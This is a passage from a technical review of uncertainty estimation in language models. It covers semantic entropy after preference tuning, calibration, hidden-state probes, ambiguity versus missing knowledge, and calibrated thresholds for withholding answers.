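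The AUROC depends on how many unanimous answers are wrong, as well as on the share of questions with unanimous answers. It would be 0.80 if 2 of the 40 unanimous answers were wrong instead of 10, and 0.58 if 20 were wrong.

### How often the samples agree

The single-cluster rate is the share of questions for which all sampled answers fall into one group. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured it before and after tuning, sampling ten answers per question at temperature 1. The 200 questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to draw out common misconceptions. The comparison includes two model families whose developers published models from intermediate stages of tuning: Zephyr, which starts from Mistral 7B, and Tulu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B.

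| Model | Training stage | Single-cluster rate | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Zephyr | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr | Supervised | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr | Supervised and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3 | Supervised | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3 | Supervised, DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

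The change in Qwen is large, but the others are small. Zephyr's rates of 1.5% and 4.0% correspond to three and eight questions, and Tulu's 0.5% corresponds to one. Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse. But the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each of Zephyr's two stages, and in Tulu it rose slightly after the supervised stage. For Qwen, no supervised-only version is public, so the effects of the stages can't be separated.

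The paper's headline rates measure agreement in spelling, not meaning. Two answers count as the same if at least 40% of the distinct pairs of neighbouring characters found in either answer appear in both. By this rule, "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" are the same answer (78% overlap), while "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different (15%). For tuned Qwen, the rate on the same 200 questions was 28.5% under this rule, 6% to 9% when Liu, the paper's sole author, grouped answers with entailment models, and 71.5% with embeddings.

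The rate also depends on answer length. The main experiments cut answers off at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered the rate from 32% to 8%, partly because long texts are less likely to overlap in spelling.

Some of the numbers also conflict. In the main text, the single-cluster rate rises from 28% to 55% as the required overlap rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but in the appendix it falls over a similar range. The rate can only fall, because a stricter rule can split clusters but never merge them. For the tuned Mistral 7B, the rate is 1.0% in one experiment and 63.3% in a later one that used 30 questions and a stricter threshold. This increase makes sense only if some other setting, such as answer length, also changed.

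With entailment grouping, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.51 on these questions. The samples formed at least two groups for more than 90% of the questions, so unanimous samples can't be the main reason semantic entropy failed. The use of TruthfulQA is a more likely cause, because a model that has learned a misconception may repeat the mistake while varying the details. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked well with chat models on more ordinary questions.

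On questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group, the token entropy of a single answer still reached an AUROC of 0.603. Liu suggests that tuning removes disagreement between answers but leaves much of the uncertainty about individual tokens. The Zephyr measurements don't support this, because token entropy fell to 66% of its base value while semantic entropy fell only to 87%, from 2.17 to 1.90 nats. But the base model's semantic entropy was already close to the maximum of 2.30 nats for ten samples, so the true fall may have been larger.

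Liu advises treating sampling as unreliable when the single-cluster rate exceeds 5%. A fixed limit is too simple, because the AUROC can be 0.80 or 0.58 at the same rate of 40%. The developer also needs to know how many of the unanimous answers are wrong.

### Why base models are better calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested far more models and proposed a theory of what tuning changes. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated over meanings if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, its most common answer should be right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

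More than 650 evaluations covered quiz questions and mathematics problems, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. Many tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident. The cleanest comparison used base, supervised and DPO versions of Mistral 7B, trained in the same way as Zephyr. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two, which is better evidence against DPO than a difference of five questions.

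The theory starts from the loss that base training minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on the choice between that answer and everything else is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696 nats. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume, plausibly but without a full proof, that training makes any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

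To reduce the probability of its most likely answer, the model has to lower the probability of every wording of it, starting with the first token. The adjustment is therefore easy only if the model's computation already provides an estimate, before the model writes anything, of how likely it is to end up giving that answer. To test this, the researchers trained small adapters on five Qwen 2.5 base models to predict, from an arithmetic problem alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Models whose distribution was easy to predict were also well calibrated. Most of the cases that were worst on both measures involved step-by-step reasoning, because the final answer then depends on text the model hasn't written yet.

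A semantic entropy probe that reads the end of the question has a similar task, since it predicts how spread out the answers will be. The adapter results suggest that such a probe should work better for direct answers than for long reasoning. This evidence is indirect, because an adapter changes the model and a linear probe doesn't.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as base training, so the theory predicts that it can preserve calibration. RLHF and DPO use different losses, so the theory neither predicts nor rules out calibration after them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), however, lists both instruction tuning and RLHF as causes of miscalibration. It adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

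A poorly calibrated model can still rank questions correctly by confidence. If tuning multiplies the odds of each question's most likely answer by 7.4, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.92 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.97, so the order stays the same. But ten samples now all agree on 42% of the questions that started at 0.6 and 72% of those that started at 0.8, up from 0.6% and 11%. It is therefore harder to tell the two groups apart from ten samples, even though their probabilities still differ.

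### How much of the lost variety was error

Semantic entropy should be low when a model reliably gets a question right, so samples that agree because tuning has removed wrong answers are not a problem for it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tried to separate the removal of wrong answers from a real narrowing of what the model can say.

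The study used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish a version from every training stage. For each prompt, the study drew 16 answers and measured their diversity as the average distance between their embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
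|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which writes out its reasoning, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised training on text from only two other models, and its later stages changed little. Switching off its written reasoning didn't restore the diversity. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost much more at the DPO stage. DPO therefore isn't always the main cause of the loss, and the training data seem to matter at least as much as the method. The comparison is imperfect because supervised training for Instruct began from the Think model, which had already lost most of its diversity.

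Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of the diversity, but they solved only 50% to 61% of school arithmetic problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Much of the extra variety consisted of wrong answers.

To estimate how much of the lost diversity came from removing errors, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, so roughly two fifths came from removing errors. Less than 10% remained on one programming test, and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. On TruthfulQA, the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than a single greedy answer for every model, because the samples converged on the misconception.

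For open-ended questions, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, attribute most of the apparent loss of diversity to better filtering and to longer answers that combine what a base model would spread over several samples. These combined answers create a different difficulty for semantic entropy. If every sample explains that some sources give Vienna and others Prague, the samples agree and the entropy is zero, although the reader can see the uncertainty in the text.

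Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, argue that earlier studies overlooked answer length. After controlling for it, they found that the relationship between entropy per token and diversity of meaning was nearly three times as strong in tuned models as in base models. Token entropy may therefore be a better guide to disagreement after tuning, which is another reason to include it as a baseline. They attribute the change to preference alignment in a conference version of the paper but to fine-tuning in general in this version, so it isn't clear which stage is responsible.

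### What a probe can recover

When a preference-tuned model's samples all agree, their semantic entropy is zero. A probe trained on those samples therefore learns to predict zero entropy, even for questions that the model always gets wrong. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the targets for their predicted distributions have the same weakness.

The probe might still give a high score to a question whose samples agree if the question's hidden state resembles those of questions with scattered answers. Liu suggests that this kind of smoothing helped Phillips and colleagues' predictor beat the measured spread of the samples for four of seven models. The way Phillips and colleagues compressed the answer embeddings is a simpler explanation. Training also works against the smoothing, because it penalizes every high score on a question whose samples agree.

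Correctness labels don't have this problem, and Tan and colleagues showed that correctness probes can detect many of these repeated errors. If there are no reference answers, the developer could get entropy labels from the base model by sampling several answers to each training question, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy. The developer would then train a probe to predict that entropy from the tuned model's hidden state, and would not need the base model after training.

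Suppose a perfectly calibrated base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 questions and 0.95 on each of another 100. The tuned model always gives the base model's favourite answer, so it gets 40 of the first hundred wrong and 5 of the second. The tuned model's semantic entropy is zero on all 200 questions, so its AUROC for detecting wrong answers is 0.5. The base model's entropy has an AUROC of 0.75, and a probe that predicted that entropy well would come close to the same score.

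Liu proposes using base models as the source of labels but doesn't test it. It could fail if tuning makes a model much more accurate, as it did for Olmo 3 on arithmetic, because the base model's uncertainty would no longer match the tuned model's. It could also fail if the base model's answers vary too much. The base Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 groups in ten samples, so nearly every question would have had a high label. Nakkiran and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt to show the model the form of answer they wanted, and a developer would probably need to do the same.

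Base labels are also unlikely to help with popular misconceptions, because a base model learns them from the same text. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory doesn't predict calibration on TruthfulQA.

### Probes on base and tuned versions of the same model

Probes can help here only if a tuned model's hidden states still contain the uncertainty that its samples no longer show. Training the same probes on the base and tuned versions of one model would test this, but there is little evidence of this kind.

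Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. For each version, they computed a truth direction by subtracting the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones. The truth directions were very similar before and after tuning, and one version's direction could be used to change how the other classified statements, but the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed. The similarity of the truth directions suggests that a correctness probe might survive tuning better than semantic entropy does. However, the statements were ready-made sentences on topics such as which country a city is in, and a probe that works on such text may not detect a model's own errors.

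The same researchers looked for the source of the change in confidence. Some neurons mainly raise or lower the model's certainty about the next token without favouring any particular token. These neurons were largely the same in both versions of the model, so they don't explain why tuned models are more confident.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* comes closer to the needed test, because its correctness probes are applied to answers that the models wrote. It covers base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. On TriviaQA, probes on the hidden states at the answer tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85 for the tuned Mistral and 0.83 for the tuned Llama, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best scores from output probabilities. The probes could also sometimes identify the right answer among several samples when the model usually gave a wrong one, so the hidden states contained information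 that a majority vote would miss.

These results show that correctness probes can work on tuned models, and the paper reports similar patterns across its models. But the results don't isolate the effect of tuning, because the base and tuned versions make different mistakes. If tuning removed easy errors, the probe's AUROC could fall even if the hidden states were just as informative. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) also compares matched versions layer by layer, but its probes predict how uncertain people are about a question, not whether the model is right.

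The published training stages of Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 would allow a better test. Researchers could train an entropy probe and a correctness probe at each stage on the same questions, then compare them on questions that every stage answers the same way, so that the errors are identical. If only the entropy probe got worse as the samples became unanimous, its labels would be the likely cause, and training it on labels from the base model might fix it. If both probes got worse, tuning would probably have made the information harder to read from the hidden states, and new entropy labels would be less likely to help.

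## Telling an ambiguous question from one the model cannot answer

Sampled answers can also disagree because the question is ambiguous, even when the model can answer each interpretation correctly. Suppose someone asks when *The Office* ended, and the model answers 2003 in five of ten samples and 2013 in the other five. The British series ended in 2003 and the American one in 2013, so both answers are correct. If the same model can't reliably answer where the composer was born, it might also split evenly, with five samples for Vienna and five for Prague. Semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for both questions. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would therefore give them the same score, even though the system should ask which series the user means and withhold its answer about the composer.

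### Uncertainty in the question and in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. More training could resolve epistemic uncertainty about where a composer was born, but not aleatoric uncertainty about which series a user means.

Aleatoric uncertainty doesn't always call for a clarifying question. "Name one essential component of the fire triangle" is clear and has three right answers: heat, fuel and oxygen. Sampled answers will differ, but the system should give one of them.

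The boundary also depends on what the system can do. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) repeats an earlier position paper's point that doubt about what a user means is aleatoric if a chatbot has to answer immediately, but epistemic if it can ask for clarification.

### Why one model's samples can't separate them

Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, write total uncertainty as a sum of two terms:

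total = H(p) + average of KL(p ‖ q) over other plausible models.

Here p is the model's distribution over meanings, and H(p) is its semantic entropy. Each q is the distribution from another model that training on the same data could equally well have produced. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

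If the other models also split evenly on *The Office*, the divergence is zero and the total is 0.69 nats. For the composer question, if half of the other models give Vienna a probability of 0.9 and the other half give Prague 0.9, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51, and the total is 1.20 nats.

We can estimate p, and therefore the entropy, from one model's samples, but those samples give no information about q. Estimating the divergence requires other models or a substitute for them. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, for example, measures disagreement among several language models of similar size.

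Park and Cho call the entropy term aleatoric, but that label is misleading for the composer question, because all 0.69 nats come from ignorance. The divergence can also fail to reflect ignorance, since it is zero if every plausible model gives Vienna and Prague a probability of one half each.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, avoid both difficulties by comparing the model with the true distribution of answers, p*:

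total = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

If users mean the two series equally often, p* for *The Office* is an even split, so the aleatoric term is 0.69 and the epistemic term is 0. The composer has only one birthplace, so the aleatoric term is 0. If that birthplace is Vienna or Prague, the epistemic term is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The two questions have the same samples and the same total, and differ only in how the total splits between the two terms.

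Tomov and colleagues prove that, whatever probabilities a model gives to K meanings, there is one possible true distribution for which its epistemic uncertainty is zero and another for which it is at least ln K. No formula that uses only the model's output distribution can tell these cases apart. The same framework explains why semantic entropy works well on quiz questions. When a question has only one right answer, the entropy of the true distribution, H(p*), is zero, and a model that spreads its probability widely can't be giving much to the right answer.

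The proof doesn't cover probes, because a hidden state can contain information that the output distribution lacks. Experiments have to test whether it does.

### Sampling on ambiguous questions

In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested sampling on Google's PaLM model. Their ambiguous questions came from AmbigQA, a set of Google searches whose possible readings annotators had written out. Examples in the prompt showed the model how to state one reading of an ambiguous question before answering. The confidence score was the share of ten samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, that matched the greedy answer. The researchers counted an answer as right if it was right under any reading.

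This score had an AUROC of 0.830 on clear questions, slightly below the 0.843 for the answer's likelihood. On AmbigQA it reached 0.821, compared with 0.731 for likelihood. Part of that gap may come from the stated readings, whose wording and length also affect the likelihood. The practical advantage was larger for an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, which could answer 52.9% of the AmbigQA questions using sampling and 27.3% using likelihood while keeping 80% of its answers right.

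Sampling therefore helped decide when to answer, but it barely helped show why an answer was unsafe. When Cole and colleagues used their scores to predict which questions were ambiguous, the best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

Tomov and colleagues report much worse results for sampling because they tested it on a different task. They built two datasets of questions with several right answers, MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553). To estimate p\*, they counted how often each answer appears in Wikipedia with the question's keywords. They tested how well each score ranks questions by the divergence KL(p\* ‖ p). The table shows the share of question pairs ranked correctly, averaged over three base models and their tuned versions, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the probes to predict this divergence from the hidden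 state at the last prompt token.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 30 samples | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network probe | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The results show that entropy is a poor measure of how far a model's answer probabilities are from the evidence, but a method that scores low here may still detect wrong answers. For example, a model that always names oxygen as a component of the fire triangle is always right. Tomov and colleagues' formula still gives this model an epistemic uncertainty of about 2.2 nats, because heat and fuel appear on Wikipedia about as often as oxygen. Cole and colleagues would count the same answer as correct.

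Tomov and colleagues' results are less clear than their conclusion that hidden states add nothing to the output distribution. On MAQA\*, the linear probe beat semantic entropy for all six models, though by only 0.04 to 0.07. When they replaced the divergence with a high or low label, a linear probe on Gemma 3 12B reached an AUROC of 0.69 on MAQA\*, against 0.56 for semantic entropy. On AmbigQA\*, semantic entropy did better, with 0.75 against 0.64 for the probe. A shortage of training questions may also have lowered the probes' scores on MAQA\*.

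### Predicting where a larger model would be confident

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, found a much stronger signal, but for single tokens. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. To label the two kinds of uncertainty automatically, they took tokens in new Wikipedia articles on which LLaMA 7B was uncertain and ran a larger LLaMA model on the same text. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was confident, and aleatoric if the larger model was also uncertain.

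A linear probe then predicted the label from the small model's hidden state alone. To stop it from relying on the small model's entropy, the researchers used only tokens for which that entropy was between 2 and 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats). They also balanced the preceding tokens across the two classes. The probe's AUROC was 0.94 with a 30-billion-parameter model as the reference and 0.93 with a 65-billion-parameter one. The best threshold on the small model's entropy reached only 0.54. Without retraining, the probes scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary proceedings and question-and-answer forums.

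This is good evidence that hidden states differ between kinds of uncertainty that look the same in the output. But the test left out cases where the larger model was neither nearly certain nor about as uncertain as the small one. Including them lowered accuracy with the 65-billion-parameter reference from about 85% to about 75%. The labels are also wrong when both models lack the same fact, such as an obscure composer's birthplace, because the method then classifies the uncertainty as aleatoric.

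A probe that works on tokens may also fail on questions. It could do well on tokens by recognising places in a sentence where only a particular name or date fits. That wouldn't help it tell the question about *The Office* from the one about the composer, since both ask for a specific fact.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that requires no training. They gave the model the text with a candidate next token attached, followed by the text again, and measured how uncertain it remained. The model should tend to copy the suggested token when it lacks a fact, but not when several continuations are plausible. The method's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B but close to chance for Pythia, another model family.

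### Attempts in 2026

Few of the newer methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty use hidden states. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the output probabilities of small "draft" models trained to imitate a large one. Its estimate adds the disagreement among the drafts to the gap between their average prediction and the large model's. A separately trained small model approximates the large model's predictions, so the large model doesn't have to be run repeatedly. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 3-billion-parameter drafts, the method cut estimation error on school arithmetic by up to 37%. The reference values came from adding random noise to the large model's weights, so the result shows agreement with that simulation and doesn't establish that the estimates match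 what the model knows.

*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states for one of its two scores. Its system infers people's intentions from text combined with images or video. The input score estimates whether the visual material and the text match, which is a different problem from whether a question is ambiguous. For the output score, the system mixes the last layers' hidden states with random weights, much as FLUE does, and a trained network turns the resulting token entropies into a risk of error. After calibration, the system combines an input risk a and an output risk e as a + (1 − a)e, so risks of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.44. The combined number is useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, but a developer would need the two separate scores to decide whether to ask for clarification or withhold the answer.

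*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) estimates the ambiguity of medical questions from a model's internal activations before the model answers.

Matsnev's method for agents uses only prompting. At each step the agent reports its confidence in the next action and, separately, how incomplete the request is. If the incompleteness score passes a threshold, the agent asks the user. Matsnev tested five models on tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. In a simulated household, the method improved the F1 score for asking at the right time by 73% over a prompt that requested a single confidence value. F1 combines the share of clarifying questions that were needed with the share of underspecified tasks on which the agent asked one. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, a 73% gain means the baseline averaged at most 0.58, which is below the 0.67 an agent would score by asking every time.

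*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) also doesn't use hidden states. Its method prompts a model to list possible clarifications of a question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. The question about *The Office* has two readings and gets 0.69 nats, while the one about the composer's birthplace has one reading and gets zero, regardless of whether the model can answer them. Earlier methods answered each clarified question and compared the answers. This can hide ambiguity, because a model with information about only the American series may answer 2013 for both readings. Leaving out the answers raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguity from 0.609 to 0.633 and reduced the generated text by a factor of 4 to 26. Even the better score is low, which shows that natural ambiguity is hard to detect.

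### Two probes and four actions

A developer can separate the two kinds of uncertainty by training one probe on ambiguity and another on correctness. For the ambiguity probe, the developer pairs unclear questions with clarified versions, runs the model on both, and trains a logistic regression to tell their hidden states apart. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) did this with 400 questions of each kind in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*. Their probes were right 91% to 97% of the time on balanced test sets, across three models and two datasets.

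The correctness probe should be trained only on unambiguous questions. If the reference answer for *The Office* is 2013, a model that answers 2003 is labeled wrong even though 2003 is correct under another reading of the question. This problem affects ordinary training data, since AmbigQA's annotators found more than half of the questions in NQ Open ambiguous.

The two scores lead to four actions.

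| | Low risk of error | High risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Clear question | Answer | Withhold the answer or look it up |
| Ambiguous question | Answer and state the reading used | Ask what the user means, then score the clarified question |

The fire triangle question belongs in the top left cell because any of the three answers is right. An entropy probe would flag it, so correctness is the better target for the second probe. The risk score is hard to interpret for an ambiguous question because the model may be able to answer it under one reading but not another. After the user replies, the system should run both probes again on the longer prompt.

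*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, so the software around the model has to trigger a clarifying question. *CLAM* (2022) found that asking for clarification selectively greatly improved accuracy on ambiguous questions without affecting clear ones.

The share of clarification requests that are unnecessary depends on how common ambiguity is. Suppose the probe flags 80% of ambiguous questions and 10% of clear ones. If half of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, it flags 400 correctly and 50 wrongly. If only 50 are ambiguous, it flags 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so about 70% of the clarification requests are unnecessary.

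### Does the ambiguity probe detect more than wording?

The accuracy above 90% in Zhang and colleagues' study is suspiciously high for a task on which Cole and colleagues reached 58% and Nahum and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.633. Zhang and colleagues made their clear questions by adding detail to unclear ones, so a probe could learn to detect the extra phrase. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" became "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" Accuracy levelled off before layer 5, and in Gemma 7B a probe using a single number from the hidden state passed 90% by layer 2. These results also suggest that the probes rely on a simple feature of the text.

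Their further tests don't rule this out. The probes transferred between the two datasets, but the clear questions in both contain added detail. Probes that used only one to three numbers from the hidden states correctly classified 89% to 98% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions as clear, but quiz questions also tend to be long and specific. Changing three numbers in Llama's hidden states made it decline or ask for clarification on 52% of the AmbigQA questions it had previously answered. But this change was tested only on ambiguous questions, so it may make Llama more likely to decline or ask for clarification on any question.

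A better test changes the wording and the ambiguity separately.

| Prompt | Expected ambiguity score |
|---|---|
| When did *The Office* end? | High |
| When did the popular television series *The Office* end? | High, despite the added words |
| When did the British *Office* end? | Low |
| I'm watching the British *Office*. When did *The Office* end? | Low |
| I'm watching a lot of television. When did *The Office* end? | High |

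The last two prompts are the most informative because they contain the same question. The probe should read the hidden state of the last prompt token here, because averaging over all tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did, would directly include the hidden states of the added sentence.

The developer should also test the probe on AmbigQA's naturally clear questions, which Google users wrote in the same style as the ambiguous ones. The probe should again outperform a classifier that uses only the words and length of each question.

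A final check is to run the probe on clear questions about obscure facts. The ambiguity score should stay low even when the model can't answer. If the score rises as the facts become more obscure, the probe is partly detecting missing knowledge, and the system will ask users to clarify questions that were already clear.

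## Setting a threshold for withholding answers

In selective answering, a system returns answers whose risk scores are below a threshold and withholds the rest. The developer chooses the threshold using fact-checked answers to held-out questions.

### Coverage and selective risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. To see how the two trade off, the developer sorts the held-out answers by risk score, withholds the riskiest first and computes both measures at each threshold. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve.

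Suppose a model answers 1,000 held-out questions and gets 100 wrong. The table gives five points on the curve for a hypothetical probe.

| Answers withheld | Wrong answers among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of withheld answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 10.0% | n/a |
| 50 | 30 | 95% | 7.4% | 60% |
| 150 | 60 | 85% | 4.7% | 40% |
| 300 | 80 | 70% | 2.9% | 27% |
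| 500 | 92 | 50% | 1.6% | 18% |

In the third row, the probe flags 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones. The system returns the other 850, of which 40 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 4.7%. But only 40% of the flagged answers are wrong, and the system withholds a tenth of the right answers. Withholding answers at random would leave the error rate at 10%, while a perfect ranking would bring it to zero with 90% of answers still returned.

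*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a threshold. The developer can set a maximum selective risk and find the threshold with the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and find the threshold with the lowest risk. With a 5% limit on risk, the developer would choose the third row. A service that can withhold at most 5% of its answers would use the second row.

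The developer can also compare the harm of wrong answers with the value of right ones. Moving from the third row to the fourth prevents 20 wrong answers and loses 130 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 6.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Why the observed error rate is not a guarantee

If 20 of 400 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could be higher. A binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound estimates how high it could plausibly be. At a true rate of 7.2%, 400 answers would contain 20 or fewer errors only 5% of the time, so 7.2% is the 95% upper bound. Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler formula but gives a looser bound of 11.1%.

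The binomial bound is below 5% only if at most 12 of the 400 answers are wrong, an observed error rate of 3%. Even with no errors, the developer would need at least 59 answers. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), between 60 and 350 calibration answers passed each candidate threshold. In four of six runs with a Qwen model, no threshold met a 5% target, even at 90% confidence.

Trying several thresholds and keeping the best one makes it more likely that the chosen threshold looks good by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves that dividing the allowed 5% chance of failure among the thresholds corrects for this, if the developer fixes the list of thresholds in advance. With five thresholds, each bound must hold with 99% confidence. In the table above, the third row has a bound of 6.1% even without the correction,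 so it misses a 5% target. The fourth row meets the target with a corrected bound of 4.7%. The guarantee therefore lowers coverage by 15 points, though a finer list of thresholds might reduce the loss. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the correction by using a binary search, which tests only about ten thresholds for 1,000 answers.

Dong and Shinnou tested the bounds using semantic entropy computed from ten samples. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and a 5% target, the binomial bound let the system answer 71.6% of questions. With Hoeffding's bound, no threshold was acceptable in 52 of 100 random splits of the data.

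In their experiments, they tested every threshold without the correction from their proof and kept the largest that passed. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but that method starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure, and their published algorithm doesn't stop. With Vicuna 13B on multiple-choice commonsense questions, no threshold passed for a 5% error target in 86 of 100 splits, and the other 14 had an average test error of 5.5%. When few splits pass, they are probably the ones whose calibration answers happened to contain unusually few errors.

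### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different kind of guarantee. It applies to any bounded loss that can't increase as the threshold gets stricter. For selective answering, the loss can be 1 when the system returns a wrong answer and 0 when it returns a right one or withholds. With n calibration questions and a target α, the developer picks the least strict threshold for which

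(wrong answers returned + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next live answer being wrong. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% target, the system may return up to 49 wrong answers to those questions. The chance of a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 5%, averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but it can be higher with the threshold from a particular set.

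This rule limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the questions answered. A system that answers 20% of questions could satisfy a 5% limit with a quarter of its answers wrong. Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, doesn't meet the rule's condition because a stricter threshold can raise that share by withholding a right answer.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the theory to selective risk. The guarantee is weaker when removing one calibration answer moves the threshold further. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring this effect can push the risk above the target. In its example, with 25 calibration answers and a 20% target, an earlier rule that picks the largest threshold that appears safe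 gives a selective risk of 20.8%.

The new method avoids the problem by starting from a threshold with a safety margin and loosening it only slightly, but it answers far fewer questions as a result. With Qwen 2.5 32B on TriviaQA and a 20% target error rate, it answered 39% of questions and got 10.4% of those answers wrong, while the earlier rule answered 64% and got 20.2% wrong. Methods that test each threshold against a high-probability bound, as the binomial approach does, answered more questions than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons. The binomial bound is also easier to explain, so it is the better default.

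### When live questions differ

Both kinds of guarantee assume that live questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Suppose the probe in the worked example still flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, but live questions are harder and the model gets 30% of them wrong. The system now answers 750 of every 1,000 questions, and 120 of those answers are wrong. The selective risk is 16% instead of 4.7%, even though the probe separates right from wrong answers as well as before.

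*Pause and Reflect* (2026) found errors of this size in practice. For two models, a threshold calibrated on an easier dataset gave several times the target error rate on a harder one. Recalibrating on 25 labelled questions from the new dataset brought the error rate back under control in every case, but the system then answered fewer questions. In *CARE* (2026), which covers omissions from medical summaries, 19 of 20 thresholds stayed within a 15% target when moved to a new dataset, although the formal guarantee no longer applied. They had been well below the target before the move, which left room for the shift.

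If only the mix of questions changes, the developer can reweight the calibration data. Suppose medical questions make up 10% of the calibration set and 40% of live traffic. Each medical question then gets a weight of 4, and every other question gets a weight of 2/3. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a weighted version of their rule keeps its guarantee, provided the error rate for each kind of question stays the same.

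### Confidently wrong answers and the error floor

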